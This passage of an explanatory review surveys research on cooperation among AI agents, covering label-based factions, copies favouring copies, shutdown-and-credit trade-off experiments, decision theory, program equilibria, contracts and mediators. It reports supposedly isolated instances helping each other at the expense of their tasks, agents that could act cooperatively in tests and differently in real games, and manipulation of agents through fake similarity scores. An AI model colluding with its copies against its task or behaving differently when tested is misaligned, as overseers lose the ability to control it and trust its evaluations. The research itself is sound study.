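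Language models nevertheless react to labels of this kind. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put nine to 25 agents from up to five model families in a group that had to agree on a leader or on members to remove. The agents split into factions by labelled family in all 24 experiments where they could see each other's labels, and in none of the 12 without labels. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them, so the agents weren't recognising their relatives by how they wrote. The labels also lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

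Meaningless group labels can have the same effect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a question and a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. For models assigned to a blue group, the rate was 16.4% when the others were also blue and 4.2% when they were green. Most of this effect went away when the models reasoned before answering.

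Such results may not require a preference for one's own kind. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, but what agents had seen their group do mattered more. After watching their group favour outsiders, agents on all fifteen models did the same.

None of these experiments required an agent to give something up for a copy of itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) came closer with a game in which two players each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds and could put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so each point contributed left the contributor 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. Some prompts told the model that it was playing another AI agent, while others named the model itself as its partner. In the first two studies, however,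 GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

In the first study, naming the partner lowered the four models' contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round when both players had instructions to put the common good first, but raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were reasoning about an opponent with abilities like their own, although the models rarely mentioned this.

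The second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning. The effects became much smaller, and among selfish players, two models contributed slightly less when the partner was named. In the third study, four copies of one model actually played together. When instructed to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if told it was playing with copies of itself, the reverse of the first study's result. Only seven of the third study's 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

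So being told about a copy can change a model's behaviour in either direction. It's unclear how much of the effect came from self-recognition, because the prompt gave a name such as GPT-4o without saying it was the model's own, and no condition named a different model for comparison.

### Continuations, forks and strangers

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, described the partner much more precisely. They told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 that they were instances on a platform where each instance earns credits by completing tasks. Every round costs an instance 10 credits, and one whose balance falls below zero shuts down for good. The model then chose between two packages of work for itself and a partner. There were four kinds of choice:

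| What is at stake | Own and partner's balance | Generous option | Other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | 100 and 100 | Partner earns 40 | Model earns an amount that varies |
| The model's survival | 9 and 20 | Partner earns 10,000 and the model shuts down | Model earns 1 and survives |
| The partner's survival | 20 and 9 | Partner earns 1 and survives | Model earns 100 and the partner shuts down |
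| Preferred tasks | 20 and 20 | Partner gets more of the work that the model itself prefers | Model keeps that work |

The choice about tasks came from an earlier observation that models will give up some credits to do work they prefer. Sol, for example, preferred labelling data to tutoring. In one of the offers, the model could give up one preferred task so that its partner got two more, which matches the payoffs in the running example.

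The partner was one of seven kinds. The prompt described the closest as "your own continuation: an instance with the same weights and same context window", and said that this context included the present choice. It described the second identically, except that it called it a "fork". The third had the same weights but a different history, and the other four had different weights. Of those four, one had similar goals, one had similar capabilities, one had mostly spent its spare resources on video games, and one was described no further.

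Perrault and Wilder also varied the setting. In the baseline, the partner would never learn of the decision. In another version, all choices were public and future partners could look them up. In a third, they told the model that it was in an evaluation that would run many times, and that its reward was the average number of credits it earned.

In the baseline, Sol valued a partner's credits as highly as its own if the partner was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and valued other partners' credits less. But it usually agreed to shut down so that its continuation could earn 10,000 credits, and almost never did so for a fork. It was also willing to give preferred tasks to a continuation in nearly half of cases, more often than to any other partner.

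A fork and a continuation have the same weights, context and current choice, so they should be equally able to return a favour and equally easy for Sol to predict. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol's different treatment of them can't come from calculating what the partner could do for it. They think Sol cares more about a partner that the prompt presents as closer to itself. With its continuation, Sol acts almost as if only their combined credits mattered. This would also explain why Sol often made the seemingly selfish choice to earn 100 credits and let its continuation shut down, rather than give the continuation 1 credit.

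Sol's choice may instead have involved no concern for anyone else. "Continuation" suggests the same individual at a later time, whereas "fork" suggests a separate one, so Sol may have regarded the 10,000 credits as its own. The prompt may have encouraged this reading, because its description of the platform mentions packages for "you and your own continuation" in every condition and never mentions forks.

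When its choices were made public, Sol gave partners more credits and more preferred tasks, as an agent concerned about its reputation would, but it was no more willing to shut down for a partner or to keep one running. In the repeated evaluation, Sol became much more selfish, although it still gave preferred tasks to its continuation.

GLM behaved in much the same way. It gave some weight to every partner's survival, about equally whether its choices were public or private. Making its choices public did make it more generous with credits and tasks towards partners unlike itself. The repeated evaluation made it less cooperative overall.

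Fable cooperated with almost everyone. It valued partners' credits as highly as its own, shut down so that they could continue, refused to let them shut down for its own gain, and nearly always accepted less appealing work to improve theirs. Publicity made little difference. The main exception was the partner that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Fable's cooperation mostly doesn't depend on getting anything in return. Such an agent hardly takes into account relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, and it would lose to takers in a market that included them.

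In the repeated evaluation, by contrast, Fable valued credits for its continuation or fork more highly than credits for other partners. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as cooperation with the partners whose behaviour it could best predict, since copies would tend to choose alike. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt promised a reward to "each model", and Fable took this to mean all instances with its weights, so a copy's credits would count towards its own score.

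### What fictional credits can show

A language model can't spend these credits, and Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that nobody knows what, if anything, models want. All three models still consistently preferred more credits to fewer, so credits worked as an incentive within the story. But a model that gives up 10,000 imaginary credits might not give up real computing power, and one that agrees to shut down in a story may only be playing the role the prompt seems to call for.

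Some of the models clearly noticed that the situation was artificial. GLM mentioned this in 19% of baseline responses and Fable in 4%, while Sol did so in four of 400 responses across all settings. These figures probably understate how often the models noticed, because even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, GLM mentioned it less than half the time. The models' stated reasons were also incomplete, since several changes in Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

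Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. The fork and the continuation involved the same imaginary credits, so the fact that the credits were imaginary can't explain why Sol treated the two conditions differently. It is unclear how far this difference would carry over to other settings, since Perrault and Wilder found that changes in framing could alter the models' behaviour dramatically. They present the results mainly as a demonstration of a method for studying future agents with more stable dispositions.

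### Why copies help one another

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI instances that were meant to be isolated helped one another, some at the expense of their own task. It might look like kin selection at work, but Perrault and Wilder point out that several different motives could produce the same behaviour, and that the public evidence doesn't distinguish between them. The motives do lead to different predictions:

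| Possible reason for helping a copy | What should happen to the helping |
|---|---|
| The agent values the group's success for its own sake | It continues even when the copy's reward conflicts with the agent's own |
| The copy pursues the same goal, so its success serves the agent's purpose | It stops when their goals diverge |
| The agent expects a favour in return or a better reputation | It declines when nobody will learn of it |
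| Copies find it easy to coordinate because they can guess what the others will do | It declines with partners that are harder to predict |

More than one of these may be true at once, and a single experiment can rarely separate them. If an agent helps a continuation more than a fork, it probably cares about something other than usefulness. But if it treats them alike, it may be calculating, or it may care about both equally. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several tests, including some with rewards, such as preferred tasks, that are of little use to the helper afterwards.

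The explanations also imply different causes in training. Rewarding whole teams could teach agents to value the group, while giving every instance the same objective could make them useful allies even if none of them values the group. A developer who wanted to prevent unwanted cooperation would have to know which had happened, because giving the copies conflicting goals should stop agents that help only because their goals coincide, but agents that value the group for its own sake would keep helping.

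## Agents that expect similar agents to choose alike

Fable may have favoured its own copies in Perrault and Wilder's repeated evaluation because it expected them to choose as it did. An agent with that expectation can have a reason to cooperate even if it doesn't care about its partner and will never meet it again. This reasoning is much older than language models, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is sound.

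### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Suppose two copies of an agent play the donation game once, with 1 added to each payoff. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies have the same weights, the same text in their context windows and the same goal of earning as much as possible, but they can't communicate.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players like these should cooperate. Any reasoning that leads one of them to a choice will lead the other to the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and 2 is better. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

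Whether he was right depends on what an agent should consider when choosing. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, including its twin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as picking the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Learning that one has cooperated is good news because the twin has probably cooperated too. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. Its choice has no effect on its twin, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does, so the agent should defect.

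Suppose that twins make the same choice 95% of the time. Those who cooperate then earn 1.9 on average and those who defect earn 1.1. Evidential theorists consider this a strong point in their favour because agents who follow their advice earn more. Causal theorists reply that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, and that each would have earned 1 more by defecting. They think cooperating here confuses signs with causes, like leaving an umbrella at home to keep the day dry. Evidential theorists answer that the umbrella is a poor comparison, because someone who has already seen the forecast learns nothing more about the weather from deciding to take an umbrella, whereas an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know what its twin will conclude.

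Philosophers know this dispute mainly from Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave behind a visible thousand. A view between the two holds that if both copies run the same computation on the same input, their choices are logically linked rather than merely correlated, so an agent could reasonably think of itself as deciding for both.

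### How similar is similar enough

Most agents will meet partners that are only partly like them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to these cases. It defines similarity, s, as the probability that another agent changes its choice in the same way as oneself. When all players follow the same strategy, a player considering a switch assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability s and otherwise keep the current strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise that player's expected payoff.

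When s is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since nobody else moves. When s is 1, all the players move together and should settle on whatever strategy is best for everyone to follow. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the calculation for two players is:

| Both now | Payoff from staying | Expected payoff from switching | Switching doesn't pay if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3(1 − s) + s = 3 − 2s | s is at least 1/2 |
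| Defect | 1 | 2s | s is at most 1/2 |

Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when 3 − 2s is at most 2, which means s must be at least 1/2. It is the only equilibrium when s is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium when s is below 1/2. In any donation game, cooperation is stable when sb is at least c.

Hamilton's rule gives the same number, with r in place of s, but for a different reason. Relatedness describes which agents meet in a population, and it determines which trait spreads whether or not anyone thinks about it. Similarity describes what one agent expects of another when deciding. In a market of identical takers, selection has no variation to work on, so the agents go on taking. If they reasoned evidentially, each would expect the others to switch along with it, and they could all start giving at once. If they reasoned causally, they would keep taking even though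 s was 1.

Kundu and colleagues define similarity equilibrium only for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs, so it doesn't directly apply to a buyer and a seller. Even in a symmetric game, a similarity equilibrium may not exist. In their version of the traveler's dilemma, with four possible prices, there is none when s is between 0.4 and 0.5.

They offer it mainly as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether a perfectly rational agent should reason this way.

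### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points in a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by a stated percentage, and that the other agent knew this too. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten trials at each step.

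When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, as in *CoopEval*. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. The change was abrupt in DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma and more gradual in Gemini and Grok. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

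Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strangest results, with a cooperation rate that peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. In its written reasoning for one trial at 80%, it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4. In one trial at 100%, it argued that both players would see that defection is dominant, so both would defect. The rate may have fallen because a belief that the partner reasons identically can support cooperating or defecting, depending on whether the model treats the choice as still undecided.

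Claude's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 also show that models can read the score differently. Claude assumed that a partner who doesn't match its choice does the opposite, in which case cooperating is better only above 75%. More often, the models assumed that such a partner would simply defect, which gives the table's 50% threshold. The switch to full cooperation between 60% and 80% is compatible with either reading.

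Changes to the payoffs give better evidence that the models were calculating. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of receiving help from 2 to 5 and then to 10, the theoretical threshold fell from 50% to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly always once the score reached 10–30%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold, and it had little effect on the models' choices. Gemini's switch also became sharper when it reasoned for longer, as it should if the model is comparing two expected payoffs.

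Other changes to the prompt affected cooperation when they shouldn't have. When partners were described as "20% different" instead of "80% similar", which means the same thing, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero, and Claude stopped altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Cooperation was much weaker in a three-player public goods game with the same rules as in *The Memory Curse*, where the pot grows by half. Gemini still contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. A contributor loses half a point and gains half a point for each partner who follows, so the threshold is still a 50% chance that each partner follows. Kundu and colleagues point out that both partners will then follow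 only 25% of the time, but the payoffs don't require both to follow. The models therefore contributed much less than they should have by their own apparent reasoning.

More capable models may be more open to the evidential argument. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. Their own experiments mostly used cheaper models, so the results may understate how readily the best current models would cooperate with their copies.

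### Where a similarity score could come from

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the partner will choose. To see whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told five models which test their score supposedly came from. Some tests were plausibly relevant, such as questions about Newcomb's problem. In others, an outside process assigned each agent random die rolls or coin tosses, so any agreement between two agents was due to chance.

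The choice of test hardly affected cooperation. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, yet at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues mention a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

They also computed real scores for pairs of the five models in two ways. One was how often the two models gave the same answer to 150 questions. For the other, each model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar they were to its own way of thinking. The models then saw only the resulting score and played the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoffs, where 1 means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated, were:

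| Questions about | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The best of these results compare well with the repeated games in *CoopEval*, where models achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation, although the two experiments used different models. The bottom row gives reason for caution, because the models rarely gave the same answers to the expert questions, yet judged themselves similar and cooperated after reading one another's explanations.

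A high rate of agreement also differs from s, because two agents may give the same answers to moral questions without either changing its choice in a game when the other does. GPT 5.4 mini never changed its choice whatever the score, so its partner's true s in this game was zero. If Gemini learned that it was 90% similar to GPT 5.4 mini, it would cooperate and get 0 while its partner got 3.

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, ran the same texts through 23 open models and measured how similarly the models arranged those texts in their internal activations. They then had all 276 pairs, including each model with itself, play four games. More similar pairs did better in all four. On the researchers' similarity scale from 0 to 1, a one-point increase was associated with about 88% more correct guesses in a game where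 one model had to find another's secret word from a one-word hint. It was also associated with about 35% higher earnings in a public goods game and about 30% higher earnings in a game where two models had to divide a dollar without their combined demands exceeding it. In a number-guessing game, the difference was under 5%.

These differences remained after Potter and colleagues accounted for gaps in general ability and size, and for whether the models came from the same family. Models from the same family tended to be more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

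The study doesn't show that the models reasoned about being alike. Potter and colleagues measured similarity separately from the games and found that similarity in the models' early layers mattered most, which suggests that similar models simply process words in similar ways. Only the public goods game closely resembles the donation game. It lasted five rounds, and players saw each other's choices and reasoning after each one, so direct reciprocity could also have contributed. One drawback of similarity was that more similar pairs wrote less varied stories and haiku after brainstorming together, though the quality didn't change.

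Agents could also learn how similar they are without being given a score. Meulemans and colleagues develop a theory of "embedded agents". In standard reinforcement learning, an agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own decision-making as outside that world. An embedded agent predicts its own actions as well. It can then learn that agents built like it tend to act as it does, and use what it learns about itself to predict them. If it finds itself leaning towards cooperation, it will think its partner more likely to cooperate too.

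This leads the agent to reason evidentially, though no one programmed it to. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium as a stable pattern in which each agent does the best it can, given how its choices are actually linked to those of others. They also define a subjective version, which depends instead on what each agent believes about those links. They prove that their agents approach the subjective version as they learn, provided that the possibilities the agents consider from the start include the true one.

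The difference between the two versions matters for cooperation because an agent that always cooperates, thinking its partner would defect if it did, may never find out whether that is true. The theory's fully worked-out agents are also idealised, since they consider every world that a computer could simulate. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to language models, which also learn to predict both what they will read and what they will write, but the proofs don't apply to any existing model.

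### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Agents can cooperate on the basis of similarity even if the philosophical dispute remains unsettled. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the game from the position of two principals who each choose a policy for their agent. Before acting, each agent sees a number that measures how different the two policies are. A principal who makes its agent less cooperative also makes it less similar to the other agent, which can see this and respond. The principal's decision therefore has an ordinary causal effect on how the other agent behaves.

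In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that total is no greater than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its agent defects whenever the noise is above 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. The other agent defects whenever the noise is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. The first principal saves 0.2 by giving less often and loses 0.1 times b. These cancel out when b is 2, as in the running example, and the principal is worse off if b is greater than 2.

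Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome in which both players do at least as well as they could guarantee for themselves. The measure only needs to output 0 or 1. If it is also symmetric between the players and is lowest for copies, the best equilibria in games like this one give both players the same payoff. But mutual defection is always an equilibrium too.

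The cooperative equilibrium is hard to reach. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex version of the prisoner's dilemma, letting each network in turn adapt to the other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended in defection or something very close to it. A policy of cooperating only with similar partners earns nothing extra until the partner has such a policy too, just as a lone tit-for-tat player gains nothing among defectors. When they first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preparation but soon unlearned some of this cooperation, and on average they kept a little over half of the possible gain.

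### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's full code don't need a similarity score. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If two players both use CliqueBot, a player who switches to any other program therefore faces defection. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two people write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, their programs will defect against each other.

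Later programs look at what the partner will do and ignore how its code is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it. When two DupocBots meet, each needs a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both will find one and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. But proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice.

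Simulation is more practical. A program called εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its partner and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. With ε at 10%, this takes nine simulations on average.

A partner that cooperates instead of defecting pays c and raises its chance of getting b by 1 − ε. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when

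1 − ε > c/b,

which is the condition for tit-for-tat with 1 − ε in place of w. Tit-for-tat uses a memory of what its partner did last time, while this program works out what its partner would do now. A wholly stateless agent could use it, as long as it can run its partner's program and the partner can't tell a simulation from the real game.

Simulation gets harder with more players, because each program has to simulate several others and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they all stop simulating at the same point.

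Cooperation of this kind can also evolve. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) applied replicator dynamics to eight programs that could read each other's code, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot. They used payoffs equivalent to a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3. The population reached full cooperation from every random starting mix they tried. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, and when they assumed the opposite answer, about 96% of the populations still reached full cooperation. DupocBot usually coexisted with exploitable programs, including the one that always cooperates. If those became common enough, defectors could return, as they can when unconditional helpers spread under a reputation system.

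Language models can read strategies written as code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a random string. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to judge.

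Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each agent revised its program after seeing the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive did little better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, but the agents played repeatedly and could respond to a trick in their next version, which they couldn't do in a single meeting with a stranger.

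### Faked similarity

All these forms of cooperation fail if an agent can look similar and then act differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the donation game means mutual defection. Testing an agent beforehand doesn't help if the agent can tell the test from the real game, because it can then cooperate in the test and defect in the game.

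Imperfect disguises do less damage. Suppose that agents cooperate only with partners that appear similar, and that a disguised defector passes as similar with probability f. The condition is the same as for reputation, because what matters in both cases is how often an agent recognises a defector in time. With 1 − f in place of q, disguise is unprofitable when

f < 1 − c/b,

so in the running example the agents must see through more than half of the disguises. If they see through all of them, they earn more than defectors however rare they are, which is an advantage over tit-for-tat.

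Unlike a reputation, a similarity check can work on the first meeting, before the defector has any record.

Current language models seem easy to fool. An agent that cooperates because of matching coin tosses would presumably also cooperate with a stranger who claimed to be 95% similar. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use made-up similarity scores to manipulate agents, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify. A trustworthy score would have to come from someone with access to both agents, such as a company that runs both.

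### Copies with different prompts

Even a genuine copy of an agent may choose differently. Kundu and colleagues note that two language-model agents are exactly the same only if they share the same model, surrounding software and instructions. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the prompt as the program that a player submits, and the model as the machine that runs it. On this view, two agents with the same weights and different prompts are different programs.

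Suppose two businesses use the same model, which cooperates with its copies, and each agent can confirm that its partner has the same weights but can't see its prompt. One business adds "never give anything away" to its agent's prompt. That agent now defects but still looks like a copy, so the other agent cooperates, and the first business gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The other business has the same incentive, and if both add the line, they get 1 each. Defection returns because neither agent can detect the change to the other's prompt.

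Hofstadter's argument is probably weaker for the owners than for their agents. A business that adds the line might expect similar businesses to add it too, but the owners are different people with different interests, so s is probably much lower between them.

Comparing whole prompts would prevent this trick but would bring back CliqueBot's problem. Two honest businesses will have prompts that differ in harmless ways, such as the company's name or the products it sells, and their agents would defect against each other. The agents only need to match in how they decide whether to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define their measure as the difference in how two policies make the present decision. For language models, one could test this by running both agents on the same cases with their real prompts in place and comparing only their choices in the dilemma. The owners wouldn't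 have to show each other their prompts, but someone they both trusted would have to run the tests, and the agents would have to be unable to recognise the tests.

Two instances with identical weights and prompts can also act differently by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70% in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, and two copies choosing independently at that rate would make the same choice in only 58% of games. Exact copies share a probability of cooperating, but their choices in a particular game can differ. Hofstadter's argument still applies to that probability, since a copy that settles on cooperating every time can expect the other to do the same, and their choices would then always match.

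## Contracts and mediators that work without memory

Two agents that will never meet again and can't tell how alike they are can still cooperate if a contract changes what they gain by defecting or a mediator makes their moves for them. Neither requires the agents to remember anything, because the terms can be in the prompt when they choose.

### A payment for defecting

Suppose that before a single round of the donation game, both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays t to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel. A player whose partner cooperates then gets b − c by cooperating and b − t by defecting. A player whose partner defects gets t − c by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when

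t > c,

so in the running example any payment above 1 is enough. With a payment of 1.5, one player's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Player defects | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more whatever the partner does. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything. Both also have a reason to sign, because each gets 1 with the contract and 0 without it.

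Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use the same example with 2 subtracted from every payoff. They also used reinforcement learning to train groups of two, four and eight agents on a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate fully when they could make such contracts, but not when they could only give each other gifts. A selfish player has no reason to give a voluntary gift once its partner has cooperated.

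Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can propose a wide enough range of payments, the players always end up with the highest possible total payoff. The proposer may keep nearly all of the gain, though. In the running example, the proposer could add a signing fee of just under 1, leaving itself with almost 2 and its partner with barely more than the 0 the partner would get without a contract. The guarantee fails if two or more agents can make proposals.

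### A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates

A mediator is a third party that makes the move for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 | −1 |
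| Player defects | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Player delegates | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the partner delegates, delegating earns 1, defecting earns 0 and cooperating without delegating loses 1. Neither player gains by changing alone, so both delegating is a Nash equilibrium. Both defecting is also an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone still gets 0. But delegating never earns less than defecting, so a player who is unsure what its partner will do loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting.

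The mediator has to defect for a lone delegator. If it cooperated, the partner could defect against it and get 2 instead of 1.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) gives a similar table and reports Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that in any symmetric game, some mediator achieves the highest total payoff and makes delegating an equilibrium. An agent can refuse to delegate, but it can't defect after delegating, because the mediator makes the move.

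Mediation is more fragile in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, a player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes. If the mediator contributed for two players when the third refused to delegate, the third would get 2, so the mediator has to withhold both contributions, and one refusal ends cooperation for everyone. In a group of ten under the same rule, if each agent delegates 95% of the time, all ten delegate only about 60% of the time. Punishing a refusal can also hurt the players who delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of a mediator that books restaurants and punishes the one person who didn't delegate by sending everyone else to the same restaurant as that person.

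### Whether agreements can evolve

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) asked in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* whether agents that make agreements could spread in a population without any of Nowak's five mechanisms. Players in their model meet once. A proposer offers to cooperate, pays a cost ε to set up the agreement, and refuses to play with anyone who declines. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay compensation δ.

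Proposers face three main rivals. Ordinary defectors decline the offer, and fake committers accept it and defect anyway. Free-riders cooperate when somebody else proposes an agreement but never pay to set one up. In the donation game, proposers earn more than any of these in an evenly split population when

ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

The limit on ε keeps free-riders from doing better than proposers, and the minimum for the compensation δ deters fake committers. In the running example, ε must be below about 0.67, and if ε is 0.2, δ must exceed 1.15.

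When the cost of setting up an agreement is low, the simulated population consists of proposers most of the time. When the cost rises past a limit, free-riders spread, followed by ordinary defectors. The limit is three times as high if proposers insist that partners share the cost. Set-up costs are probably low for AI agents, which can draft terms in seconds, although checking whether a partner has kept them may take more effort.

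### What CoopEval proves

A theorem by Tewolde and colleagues covers contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation. It applies to any equilibrium of a one-round game and any outcome that every player prefers to that equilibrium. In the donation game, these would be mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Each of the four mechanisms can sustain the preferred outcome in an equilibrium where nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out.

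Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds. Reputation also needs its fuller form, in which players can trace the records of a partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners, back to the start. If players see only the partner's own record, the proof gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

The proof uses much the same plan for all four mechanisms. Everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome, and if anybody deviates, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. Under repetition and reputation, the players must know about earlier rounds to do this. With a contract or mediator, they only need to know which terms won and, for a contract, whether everyone signed.

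The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. For example, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract that the others will reject.

### How the models used the mechanisms

CoopEval, which included the repeated games described earlier, also tested the same six models on the same four social dilemmas under the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues ran nearly every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

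Under reputation, as under repetition, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and at most three past rounds were visible, but partners changed every round. One form of reputation showed only the partner's own recent games, and the fuller form also showed the recent games of that partner's earlier partners.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and software broke ties at random. The models then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed. The prompt restated the winning terms, so an instance with no memory of the earlier stages could have made the final decision.

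On the same scale as before, from universal defection (0) to universal cooperation (1), the average payoffs were:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
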